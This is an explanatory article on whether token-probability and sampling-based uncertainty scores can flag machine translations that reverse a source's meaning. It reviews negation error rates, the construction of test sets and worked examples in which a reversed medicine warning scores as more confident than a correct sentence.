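# Can uncertainty estimates flag reversed meaning in machine translation?

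## What a meaning reversal is and what an uncertainty score measures

A meaning reversal, also called a semantic inversion, is a machine translation output that states the opposite of what its source says. Many translation mistakes show up as odd words or broken grammar, but a meaning reversal often reads as fluent prose. For example, suppose a German package leaflet says "Nehmen Sie dieses Medikament nicht mit Alkohol ein" ("Do not take this medicine with alcohol"), and the system produces "Take this medicine with alcohol." The system has left out "nicht" ("not") but translated everything else correctly, and a reader who doesn't know German would see nothing wrong with the English.

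Such failures are rare in some current tests. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports near-perfect preservation of negation in six open models. But a single failure on a medicine leaflet could hurt someone, so it would be useful to catch them automatically. A translation model computes a probability for each word it produces. From those probabilities, from repeated runs or from the model's internal states, engineers can compute an uncertainty score, which is any number intended to rise when the output is likely to be wrong. Software could then hold back the highest-scoring segments, usually single sentences or short paragraphs, for a human translator. This would catch meaning reversals only if they raise the score, which depends on what the score measures.

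### The forms a reversal takes

Negation is the clearest case of reversed meaning. *It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) describes negation in its simplest form as reversing the truth value of a sentence. For example, "Skies are blue" and "Skies are not blue" cannot both be true of the same sky. Instructions are neither true nor false, but a similar test works for them, because nobody can obey an instruction and its negation at once. English and German mark negation with a separate particle, Lithuanian with a prefix on the word, and Finnish with a special auxiliary verb.

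A system can drop a negation marker or add one that the source lacks. Hossain and colleagues give an example of a dropped marker from a 2018 translation contest. A Turkish sentence advises people who cannot take heat from voters not to run for public office. The best system in the contest translated it as "if you can't take criticism from voters, you're a candidate for state duty". The system kept the negation in the condition but dropped the one in the advice, which reversed the advice.

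Other reversals come from replacing a word with its antonym rather than dropping a "not". In a Lithuanian news item from the same study, the lawyer for a dead motorcyclist's family asks a court to overturn an acquittal. In the system's English translation, the lawyer asks for the conviction to be lifted, which puts the family on the defendant's side. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, a 2021 study of how automatic metrics treat such errors, also lists dialect expressions and contronyms (words with two opposite senses, such as "sanction") as causes. It associates the problem especially with online text in languages with little training data.

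A translation can also drop the negation word and keep the meaning. Nguyen and colleagues found 44 negated Chinese sentences that their models translated into English with an antonym or a negative prefix, as in "unwilling". Counting the negation words on each side is therefore a poor test, because it would flag "unwilling" and miss the Lithuanian lawyer example.

A translation can also swap who did what to whom. German marks the object of a verb on its article, so the object can come first. The invented sentence "Den Arzt ruft der Patient an" means that the patient phones the doctor, but a system that follows the word order will translate it as the doctor phoning the patient. Conditions and comparisons can also be reversed without an obvious sign of error. For example, "take only if you have a fever" can become "do not take if you have a fever", and "at least four hours apart" can become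 "at most four hours apart".

A change in certainty is a borderline case of meaning reversal. A patient might act in opposite ways on a result that is "possibly" harmless and one that is "certainly" harmless, but the two descriptions are not opposites. The best-known scheme for labelling these errors includes changes in certainty. It comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, whose yearly contests compare systems on shared data. One of the 2021 contests was on critical error detection, a yes-or-no judgement on whether a translation changes the meaning in a harmful way. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples*, the guidelines for the contest's professional annotators, lists five kinds of error: toxicity, health and safety, names, numbers and units, and "sentiment polarity or negation".

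That last category covers a translation that introduces or removes a negation, with or without an explicit negation word, or that reverses the sentiment of the sentence. Its examples include "Don't buy this product!" becoming "Do buy this product!" and "This is unbelievable" becoming "This is believable". Replacing "possibly" with "with certainty" also counts. Merely weakening a negation does not count. "I did not say this" is acceptable under the guidelines for "I never said this" because the main meaning survives. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026), which tests language models on the same task, still uses the five categories but restates this one as a flipped negation or polarity, or a statement that the translation has materially strengthened or weakened.

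The category only partly matches the idea of a meaning reversal. Sentiment can change without any statement turning into its opposite, and the definition does not mention swapped roles. Some reversals may also be placed in another category. The leaflet sentence, for example, fits both the negation category and the health and safety category. A result for all critical errors, including mistranslated names, is therefore only indirect evidence about reversals.

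### How a translation model assigns probabilities

A translation model builds its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure for the systems of its day. The network first converts the source sentence into a series of internal states. From these and the tokens it has produced so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which had about 40,000 tokens in that paper. The software picks one, adds it to the output and repeats the step until it picks an end-of-sentence marker. It may also keep a few of the most probable partial translations at each step, which is called beam search. A large language model asked to translate uses the same loop, with the source sentence in its prompt.

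Write $x$ for the source, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The token probability is

$$p_t = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Surprisal is its negative logarithm, here in bits:

$$s_t = -\log_2 p_t.$$

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits. Entropy takes in the whole vocabulary $V$ at that position:

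$$H_t = -\sum_{w \in V} p(w \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\log_2 p(w \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Entropy is low when one token holds nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Surprisal depends on which token the software picked, but Dinh and Niehues (2025) point out in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* that entropy at a given position is the same whether the software picked the most probable token or an unlikely one.

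In the leaflet sentence, an output that begins with "Take" can still be correct, as in "Take this medicine without alcohol", so the meaning isn't reversed until the word "with". Suppose the model gives "with" a probability of 0.97 and "without" the remaining 0.03 (the numbers are invented). The surprisal of "with" is then 0.04 bits and the entropy is 0.19 bits, both close to zero. Now suppose another model, at the start of the sentence, splits its probability evenly among "Do", "Don't", "Never" and "Avoid". Surprisal and entropy are both 2 bits, roughly ten times the entropy at "with", even though each of the four words can begin a correct translation.

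### Wording, meaning and correctness

That contrast comes from running together three questions: whether the model was unsure of its wording, whether it was unsure of the meaning, and whether the meaning is right. ("Unsure" here means only that the probability is spread over several options.)

Translation models are normally uncertain about wording, because one meaning can be worded in many ways. Dinh and Niehues give examples from Whisper, a speech model, translating spoken Vietnamese into English. At one point the model gave high probability to "elephants", which was correct. At another it gave low probability to every candidate and produced "raccoons" where the speaker had said giraffes. In both cases the probability matched whether the word was correct. At a third point, however, the model spread its probability over a comma, "like" and "such as", any of which would have been acceptable.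 Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 translations per sentence from an English–French model, and these covered only 24.9% of the probability that the model assigned to whole sentences. That was a 2018 system, and the share will differ for others, but the same reason for the spread still applies.

*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) traces variation in text to three steps: a speaker works out what the input means, decides what to convey, and finds words for it. In translation, the meaning of the source settles the second step, which is wide open in conversation or storytelling. This makes translation a good case for using uncertainty about meaning to find reversals, because when the source sentence is clear, outputs with different meanings suggest that something is wrong.

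High uncertainty can come from an ambiguous source sentence as well as from a failing model. The Greek sentence "Τρώει" can mean that he, she or it eats, so a model that spreads its probability over the three is behaving properly. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a test on the hypothesis that ambiguous sentences will give translations with a wider range of meanings. It draws 50 translations of each sentence and measures the range by semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the distribution over meanings after an equivalence test has grouped the outputs that mean the same.

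A translation is right if its meaning matches the source, and the spread of the model's outputs is not enough to tell whether it does. The table gives four invented patterns for the leaflet sentence.

| Output over many runs | Spread over wordings | Spread over meanings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not take…", "Never take…" and "Avoid taking…", equally often | wide | none | right |
| "Do not take…" and "Take…", equally often | moderate | wide | right half the time |
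| "Do not take…" every time | none | none | right |
| "Take…" every time | none | none | wrong |

A score based on wording is highest for the harmless pattern with three phrasings. A score based on meaning does better, identifying the model that alternates between "Do not take" and "Take". Neither score can distinguish a model that always produces the correct sentence from one that always produces the dangerous one.

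### Several good answers, or too little knowledge

Researchers often divide uncertainty by its origin. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) define aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty that comes from noise in the process that generates the data and that more data of the same kind will not remove. They define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right settings of the model and that more data can in principle reduce. In translation, aleatoric uncertainty includes uncertainty about whether to write "Do not take" or "Never take". Epistemic uncertainty would arise if the training data had contained hardly any examples of the German construction.

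Flagging errors calls for a measure of epistemic uncertainty without aleatoric uncertainty, but the two are hard to separate. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) treats the entropy of the output distribution as total uncertainty, the sum of both, and notes that the epistemic part is hard to estimate, especially for very large models. The boundary between the two can also change. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. Baan and colleagues object that it confuses where uncertainty comes from with whether anyone can reduce it. For example, variation in a translation's wording looks irreducible until someone gives the translators a style guide.

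Bad training data complicates the division further. Ott and colleagues distinguish the task's intrinsic uncertainty, which arises because a sentence can have several equally good translations, from extrinsic uncertainty caused by noisy data. In two standard collections, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs had a "translation" that was mostly a copy of the source, and the researchers' models learned to produce copies. A model could similarly learn to drop negations from pairs in which a careless translator had dropped them, and more such pairs would make it more confident in the error.

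### Judging a score

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 90% of the outputs it gives 90% confidence are right. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) applies a common measure of calibration to translation, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Discrimination is how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong outputs above right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn wrong output scores higher than a randomly drawn right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

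*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination. A system that translates 990 of 1,000 leaflet sentences correctly, reverses the meaning of the other ten and assigns 99% confidence to every translation is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, and nobody could find the ten reversals from the scores. A score used as an alarm therefore needs good discrimination first.

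Quality estimation is the wider task of predicting how good a translation is from the source and the output, without a human reference translation. An uncertainty score is one way to attempt this with little extra computation. Another is to train a separate model on translations that people have graded, which Dinh and Niehues treat as an upper bound for their own probability-based method. The difference matters for reversals because a separate model takes both the source and the finished translation as input, whereas the translation model's probabilities only measure how likely the output was compared with the alternatives.

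Marashian and colleagues note that those probabilities reflect certainty among alternatives rather than correctness. Baan and colleagues go further, saying it is "not obvious" why the predictive distribution should indicate error at all. In practice it often does, as the raccoon example suggests, because a model that lacks the knowledge to choose tends to spread its probability. But a model can also reverse the meaning without spreading its probability. Studies of question answering, a different task, have documented wrong answers that models give with high certainty, including *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025). *HACK* (2025) describes cases where the model also has the correct knowledge. If the German "nicht" has no effect on the model's choice at "with", the probabilities for "Take this medicine with alcohol" can look just like those for a correct translation of a leaflet that did recommend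 taking it with alcohol.

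## Collecting real and constructed reversals to test on

Testing whether an uncertainty score rises on reversed translations requires examples that bilingual readers have checked. Researchers can search the output of real systems for reversals, or reverse correct translations on purpose. Searching takes a long time if reversals are rare, so it helps to know how often they occur.

### How often systems reverse a meaning

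The older evidence is about negation. Hossain and colleagues compared the scores that human judges gave to translations of sentences with and without negation at the 2018 and 2019 WMT contests, in 17 translation directions. WMT adjusts the scores for each judge, so that 0 is the judge's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. In several directions the best system did worse on negation. From Lithuanian into English, for example, it scored 0.234 over all sentences and 0.093 on those with negation. The largest percentage drop, 68.9% from Turkish into English, was only from 0.045 to 0.014, or three hundredths of a standard deviation. From Finnish, Chinese and Kazakh into English, sentences with negation scored above the average. The scores also cover the whole translation, so a low one may reflect a clumsy phrase rather than a reversal.

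In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) trained translation models on WMT's 2017 data and checked by hand how they translated each negation. The models got 95.7% of negations right from English into German, 94.8% from German into English, 93.4% from English into Chinese and 91.7% from Chinese into English. These figures include translations that kept the sense without a negation word, which make up more than a tenth of the cases from Chinese into English. The main error was leaving the negation out, except from German into English, where the models left out none.

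The other 4% to 8% were not all reversals, because Tang and colleagues also counted a translation as wrong if it kept the negation but mistranslated the word it applied to. Such an error sometimes reverses the meaning, as in one of their Sherlock Holmes sentences, where "spare no expense" became Chinese for not spending money.

Conflicting earlier results partly motivated this work. One earlier test found no mistakes in 33 negated English sentences translated into Polish. But a system that gets 8% of negations wrong would still translate all 33 correctly about 6% of the time, so a test of that size can't rule out a serious problem.

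Much more recently, Nguyen and colleagues tested six open models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Their main set has 216 sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, each in an affirmative and a negated version. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, judged whether the main clause of each translation was affirmative or negated. For all six models, this matched the source at least 97% of the time from English and 93% into English, with slightly lower rates for negated sentences.

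At 93%, about 15 of 216 sentences count as failures. Some of these may not be reversals, because failures also include translations that lack the main clause or leave its polarity unclear. The judge model also makes mistakes. When people checked its decisions on a related task, identifying whether one translation was a clean reversal of another, they disagreed with it in 6.3% of cases.

The same researchers also translated 100 short negated Chinese sentences, such as "He is not happy with the price", into English with each of the six models. A search for negation words flagged 49 of the 600 translations as failures, but 44 of those contained an antonym or a negative prefix. That leaves five possible reversals, or less than 1% of the translations.

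But those short sentences are easy by design. Each has one clause and one standard negation word, so "never" and "nothing" don't appear. The English sentences negate only forms of "be" and modal verbs such as "can". The Chinese and Vietnamese sentences exclude the words for "don't" in a command. So in these three languages, the short set contains nothing like "Do not take this medicine with alcohol".

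The 216 longer sentences come from FLORES-200, a standard multilingual test collection, and read more naturally. The researchers left out sentences with verbs such as "think" and "believe", because "I don't think he came" really denies that he came. They also rejected sentences in which the negation fell in a subordinate clause or had two readings that would translate differently. A sentence had to pass the checks in all four languages, which reduced 795 candidates to 216. Neither set tests swapped roles or reversed comparisons.

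These figures allow a rough estimate of how many segments contain a reversed negation. Hossain and colleagues found negation in 9.6% to 20% of the sentences in WMT's news data. If 20% of sentences contain a negation and systems get 7% of those wrong, 1.4% of all segments fail. If 10% contain a negation and systems get 3% of those wrong, 0.3% fail. The share of all segments that contain a reversal is the base rate, which affects the number of false alarms. Both estimates use the lowest rates among six fairly small models and ignore reversals that don't involve negation. The failure rate may also be higher in other kinds of text, since 23% to 29% of sentences in online reviews contain a negation.

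There is less evidence from real use. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss non-profit, pays translators to check and correct AI translations of Wikipedia articles. In late 2025 it tracked the corrections to 119 articles in ten language pairs. Its founder, John Zimmerman, reports in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that the translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication. About three quarters of the corrections addressed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest addressed weaknesses in the source article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning of the original.

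That last figure is a share of errors, so converting it to a share of segments requires the number of errors per segment. In an invented example, if 1,000 segments contain 300 errors, 15 to 18 of those errors alter the meaning, and they affect at most 1.8% of the segments. If the 1,000 segments contain only 50 errors, at most 0.3% of the segments are affected.

A translation error can also change the meaning without reversing it. A Swedish press report, Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, describes two errors that professional translators found. One system turned the Greek letter for "micro" into "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too large. Another turned a French legal phrase for "Mrs X, married to Y" into a statement that X was marrying Y. Both errors are serious, but neither states the opposite of its source. Realtid adds that Wikipedia editors restricted several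 of OKA's translators after finding fabricated material in their work, including false citations, which is a reason for some caution about OKA's assessment of its own translations.

### Finding natural reversals and agreeing on them

If between 0.3% and 1.4% of segments contain a reversal, collecting 100 natural reversals means checking roughly 7,000 to 33,000 segments. A filter can reduce the work. Tang and colleagues used short lists of negation words to look for Chinese–English sentence pairs with a negation on only one side, and 17.4% of their training data matched. But when they read 100 randomly chosen pairs, the lists had misclassified 30 of them. For example, the Chinese name for South Africa contains a character that also marks negation.

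A filter like this can help a builder decide which translations to read first, but it mostly finds dropped negations and misses reversals like the one involving the Lithuanian lawyer. The builder should therefore also read a random sample, which is the only way to estimate the base rate of reversals.

People then have to agree on which translations are wrong. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to mark the errors in 225 segments that DeepL, a commercial system, had translated into nine languages. They compared these marks with those of five automatic annotators. The best of the five, GPT-5.2, reached an F1 score of 0.55, where 1 means its marks match the translators' exactly. They attribute the low agreement partly to different choices about where an error starts and ends,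 and partly to different views of what counts as an error. They had only one translator per language, so their study doesn't show how often two translators would agree.

Some errors are already in the source. Thellmann and colleagues cite an English test question that has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "planets". DeepL translated the mistake faithfully into German. But if a leaflet is missing a "not" and the system restores it, the translation reverses the source's meaning even though it is safer for the patient. Whoever builds the test set should remove such cases or label them separately.

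In *Using Model Disagreement to Identify Unstable Regions in MT Evaluation*, Iakivchuk (2026) studied 34,192 segments that professionals had graded as having no error, a minor error or a major error. A GPT-4o model trained on part of the data predicted only 61.7% of the grades correctly in a held-out part. Iakivchuk then split further segments by whether the model matched the human grade, and trained a new model on each group. The model trained on matches graded 91.3% of other matches correctly, but only 20.8% of mismatches. The model trained on mismatches graded 53.4% of other mismatches and 15.2% of matches correctly.

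Iakivchuk concludes that the data behave as if they contain incompatible standards of severity. That may be so, but splitting the data this way could produce much of the pattern by itself. A model trained only on cases where the first model was right will tend to imitate it, and so fail where the first model failed. The graders' random slips would also end up among the mismatches.

Annotators should find it easier to agree on whether a translation reverses the meaning than on how severe an error is, because the question is narrower. They will still disagree on some cases. Iakivchuk cites a 2021 study by Popović, which found that disagreement about phenomena spanning several words, including negation, is inherent in evaluation rather than a mistake by the annotators.

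### Constructing reversals

Editing a correct translation is much quicker than searching for a wrong one. Tang and colleagues used LingEval97, an English–German collection that includes 26,803 translations with automatically reversed polarity. The edits delete or insert "nicht" ("not"), swap "kein" ("no") and "ein" ("a"), or remove or add the prefix "un-". For Chinese, the researchers made a similar set by hand, with 2,005 deletions and 3,062 insertions of negation. Their models scored the reversed translation above the correct one more often after a deletion than after an insertion, so a test set should contain both, with separate results for each.

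Antonym swaps and role swaps take more care. A dictionary or a language model can suggest an antonym, but a person needs to confirm that it is an opposite in that sentence. A role swap is a useful test only if both versions make sense. "The doctor phones the patient" is a plausible mistake for "The patient phones the doctor", but "The tablet swallows the patient" is nonsense, so a detector could catch it without looking at the source.

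The main weakness of constructed reversals is that the translation system didn't produce them. Tang and colleagues make this point about their own sets, whose edited human translations differ a good deal from what a model generates. Suppose a model translates the leaflet correctly and someone then deletes the "not". The model will probably give the edited sentence a low probability, because it generated the correct one instead. But when a model reverses the meaning itself, it has usually given the reversed wording a fairly high probability. A score based on token probabilities will therefore tend to perform better on constructed reversals than on natural ones.

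Scores that measure the spread of repeated translations depend only on the model and the source sentence, so a correct translation and a reversal made by editing it would get the same score. Constructed reversals can test such a method only if it also compares the translation being scored with the repeated translations.

Nguyen and colleagues can make a model produce a reversal by altering its internal states while it translates. This avoids editing the text afterwards, but may also change the probabilities the test is supposed to measure.

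### The WMT and SynCED datasets

Three English–German datasets already exist for critical error detection.

| Dataset | Training segments | Other segments | Share with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2021 | about 8,000 | 1,000 for development, 1,000 for testing | about 28% |
| WMT 2022 | 155,511 | 17,280 for development | 5.7% in training, 5.5% in development |
| SynCED-EnDe 2025 | 8,000 | 1,000 for evaluation | 50% |

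*SynCED-EnDe 2025* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2025) describes the WMT 2021 data as comments from Wikipedia. Three people labelled each translation, and the majority decided whether it contained a critical error. The released data don't label the contest's five kinds of error consistently, so anyone building a test set of only reversals has to label the errors again.

The WMT 2022 set is much larger and has a lower share of errors. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* says this imbalance reflects real-world conditions. That would be true only if the errors arose naturally in a random sample of translations, and the paper's description of the data doesn't explain how they arose. It also says the 2022 set has clearer lexical cues to the errors than the 2021 set, which one might expect if someone had inserted them on purpose. A builder should check the contest organisers' own report before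 treating these errors as natural. Neither the 5.7% nor the 28% is good evidence of how often systems make critical errors, let alone reversals.

SynCED-EnDe is a synthetic dataset. Chopra and colleagues collected English sentences of up to 30 tokens from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and GOV.UK, the British government's website. They used only material from August 2024 to August 2025, to reduce the chance that language models had already seen it in training. DeepL translated the sentences into German, and GPT-4o then inserted one error at a time. In the category closest to reversals, GPT-4o was told to flip the negation or sentiment. This category accounts for 800 of the 4,000 errors in the training set and 100 of the 500 in the evaluation set. Language models checked the evaluation set in three rounds, and people then verified it by hand. The training set had only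 the automatic checks.

The recipe has a flaw that new test sets should avoid. GPT-4o rewrote the translations in the erroneous half, but Chopra and colleagues describe no harmless rewriting of the correct half, so a detector could learn to recognise GPT-4o's edits without learning anything about meaning. The same type of detector scores much higher on SynCED-EnDe than on WMT 2021. Chopra and colleagues credit the balanced classes and cleaner labels, but easier errors or traces of the editing could also raise the scores.

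### Assembling a usable set

The best starting material is the system's own translations of the kind of text it will handle in use. Bilingual readers should first confirm that each translation is correct. An editor then makes two versions of each translation, one that reverses the meaning and one that preserves it, using the same kind of edit and changing the same number of words. The examples below are invented.

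| Edit | Correct translation | Reversal | Harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | You must not take this medicine together with alcohol. | You must take this medicine together with alcohol. | You must not take this medicine with alcohol. |
| Insert one word | The doctor says the tablets are safe. | The doctor says the tablets are not safe. | The doctor says that the tablets are safe. |
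| Replace one word | Stop the treatment if the rash gets worse. | Stop the treatment if the rash gets better. | Stop the treatment if the rash becomes worse. |
| Change the order | On Monday the patient phones the doctor. | On Monday the doctor phones the patient. | The patient phones the doctor on Monday. |

The harmless edits show whether a score responds to a change in meaning or to any change in the text. If the score rises as much for "becomes worse" as for "gets better", it is no use for finding reversals. The same person or model should make both the harmless edits and the reversals, so that a detector can't tell them apart by style. Including correct translations that have no negation word, such as "unwilling" for "not willing", also helps expose detectors that just count negation words.

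The set should cover several languages that mark negation in different ways, such as German, Lithuanian and Finnish, and both translation directions for each pair. Tang and colleagues found dropped negations from English into German but none from German into English, so a result in one direction may not hold in the other. The set should also include separate examples of prohibitions, "never", conditions and swapped roles, since the short sentences used by Nguyen and colleagues leave most of these out.

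At least two bilingual readers should then label each version independently. They will probably agree more often if, instead of rating severity on a scale, they answer a narrow question such as "Would someone who relied on this translation believe or do the opposite of what the source says?" The builder should keep every reader's answer and report the disputed cases separately, because a majority vote would hide the sentences on which a detector and a careful person might reasonably differ.

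All versions of a sentence belong in the same split of the data. If the correct translation is in the training set and its reversal is in the test set, a detector may do well because it has memorized the sentence. For their short sentences, Nguyen and colleagues also keep each predicate within a single split.

Constructed reversals are suitable for developing a method and comparing versions of it. Natural reversals should be saved for the final test, because they are the errors the system will have to catch in use. If there are too few, a weaker translation model will produce more, but its mistakes may come with higher uncertainty than those of the model under test, so the two models' results should be kept separate.

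The number of reversals in the final test limits how precisely it can measure a detector's performance. If a detector finds 90 of 100 reversals, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 83% to 94%. If it finds 18 of 20, also 90%, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

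## Scoring a translation by its token probabilities

Uncertainty scores based on token probabilities take the least computation, so a developer with a test set of reversed translations will probably try them first. These scores help find bad translations, but they can make a translation with reversed meaning look safer than a correct one.

### Four scores

The most common score is the mean log-probability of the tokens. For a translation of $T$ tokens, it is

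$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Negating $\ell$ gives the mean surprisal, $-\ell$. Dividing by $T$ keeps long translations from scoring lower just because they have more tokens.

The lowest token probability, $\min_t p_t$, ignores everything except the least likely token in the translation. The mean token entropy also takes in the words that the model did not choose:

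$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t.$$

The fourth score, Monte Carlo dropout variance, requires several passes through the model. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in the network. Engineers normally disable it once training ends, but here they leave it on and score the same translation $N$ times, with different units switched off each time. If $\ell_n$ is the mean log-probability on pass $n$, the average and variance are

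$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n^2 - \bar{\ell}^{\,2}.$$

High variance means the probability depends heavily on which units happen to be on. Researchers treat this as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, since a model that has learned a translation well should give it a similar probability on each pass.

### Results on ordinary translation errors

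Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) ran an influential early test of these scores in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a translation model for each of six language pairs and used it to translate sentences from Wikipedia. Professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between each score and the ratings on 1,000 test segments per language pair. A correlation of 1 means the ratings rise in a straight line with the score, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The table reverses the sign of entropy and variance, so a higher number is always better.

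| Language pair | Mean log-probability | Mean token entropy | Dropout average | Dropout variance | Best trained quality model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Estonian–English | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Nepali–English | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Sinhala–English | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| English–Chinese | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
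| English–German | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

Averaging the score over 30 dropout passes beat using a single pass for every language pair. For four pairs, it came close to the best quality model trained on human ratings, which used 7,000 rated translations per pair. Variance alone did much worse because, according to Fomicheva and colleagues, it doesn't measure how probable the translation was.

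Dropout also helped identify unfamiliar text. Without it, the Estonian–English model gave its translations nearly the same average log-probability on text like its training data (−0.440) as on text far from it (−0.445). With dropout, the averages were −0.592 and −0.685. A builder who relies on a single pass may get little warning when users submit a new kind of document.

The English–German results are the most relevant to a good modern system, and they are the weakest. Half of those translations were rated 88.7 or higher, so there was little variation in quality to predict, and a score with a low correlation there could still catch a rare, serious error. The high correlations elsewhere don't prove that a score would catch a reversed meaning, because a score can correlate well with the ratings just by separating garbled translations from readable ones.

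Word-level tests address the problem more directly because they check whether a score rises at the error. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 methods in 12 translation directions. It used three datasets in which people had either marked the errors in a translation or corrected it, and counted the marked or changed tokens as errors. Each dataset used a different translation model: mBART-50, Aya23 (a 35-billion-parameter large language model) and NLLB.

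Their main measure is average precision. To compute it, they sort the tokens from most to least suspicious, calculate the share of errors among the tokens so far at each real error, and average those shares. Random sorting gives a value equal to the share of errors in the whole dataset.

| Method | mBART-50 | Aya23 | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
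| Token entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Dropout variance of surprisal | 0.47 | not tested | 0.26 |
| XCOMET-XXL, a trained error detector | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

All the probability scores beat chance, but not by much. For Aya23, an average precision of 0.10 means roughly nine false alarms for each real error. Even the trained detector reached only 0.16. Dropout variance was the best of the scores that need no training, though it did poorly on whole sentences in the earlier study. Sarti and colleagues could not test it on Aya23, whose layers have no dropout, so developers using similar language models may not be able to use it either.

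Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about errors. Six editors corrected each NLLB translation, and when the researchers scored each editor's changes against those of the others, the average precision was only 0.28. In one example, an English sentence about people who "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps was translated into Italian as making an extra jump, and the six editors corrected it differently. Many of these edits concern style or idiom. A score could match the edits well and still be poor at finding reversals, which are at most a small part of such data.

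### A reversal that scores better than a correct sentence

To see how these scores can fail, suppose a system translates two sentences from a German leaflet. It reverses the warning about alcohol, producing "Take this medicine with alcohol." It correctly translates the storage instruction as "Store the medicine in a cool place." Each word and full stop counts as one token.

In the reversed sentence, the model gives "Take" a probability of 0.70. The remaining 0.30 goes to words that would have begun a correct translation: "Do" has 0.20, and "Never" and "Avoid" have 0.05 each. The other five tokens each have a probability of 0.95, with 0.05 left for one harmless alternative, such as "alongside" for "with". The mean surprisal is

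$$\frac{-\ln 0.70 - 5\ln 0.95}{6} \approx 0.10 \text{ nats}.$$

In the correct sentence, "Store" has a probability of 0.45, "Keep" has 0.40, and nearly all of the remaining 0.15 goes to "Place". For "medicine" the probability is 0.50, with 0.45 on "medication" and 0.05 on "drug". The other six tokens have 0.95 each, again with one harmless alternative. The mean surprisal is

$$\frac{-\ln 0.45 - \ln 0.50 - 6\ln 0.95}{8} \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}.$$

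The correct translation therefore looks more than twice as doubtful as the dangerous one. Other simple scores also get the order wrong.

| Score | Reversed: "Take this medicine with alcohol." | Correct: "Store the medicine in a cool place." |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 0.10 nats | 0.22 nats |
| Lowest token probability | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.31 nats | 0.38 nats |
| Highest token entropy | 0.87 nats | 1.01 nats |

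Any threshold on these scores that sends the first sentence to a human translator will also send the second. The model's probabilities still contain a useful warning, because 30% of the probability at the first word of the reversed sentence belongs to translations with the opposite meaning. However, these scores don't distinguish that 30% from the probability on "Keep" and "medication".

### Synonyms, averages and missing words

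Synonyms are one cause of the wrong ranking. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so when several words are good, the probability that a single good word could have received is split among them. Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, trace this to the way models learn. If "Ich werde anfangen" is translated in the training data once as "I will begin" and once as "I will start", the model can't give either "begin" or "start" a probability close to 1 without a large penalty on the other example, so it learns to divide the probability between them.

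They found the same effect in real translations. One system translated a German headline as "Brief note on the press – Friday", which human raters scored at 0.98 out of 1. But the model they used for scoring gave "Brief" a probability of 0.19, because "Short" had 0.40 and "A" had 0.34. Multiplying the token probabilities gave the translation a score of 0.02. In another translation, which the raters scored at 0.97, "Switch" had a probability of 0.05, behind "Proceed", "Continue", "Move", "Go" and "Advance".

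The lowest token probability in a translation is a poor warning sign on its own because low probabilities are common. Ott and colleagues found that about 20% of the tokens in their English–French system's output had a probability below 0.7. If such tokens were scattered at random, about 83% of eight-token sentences would contain at least one. A reversal at "Take", which has a probability of 0.70, would therefore be hard to pick out.

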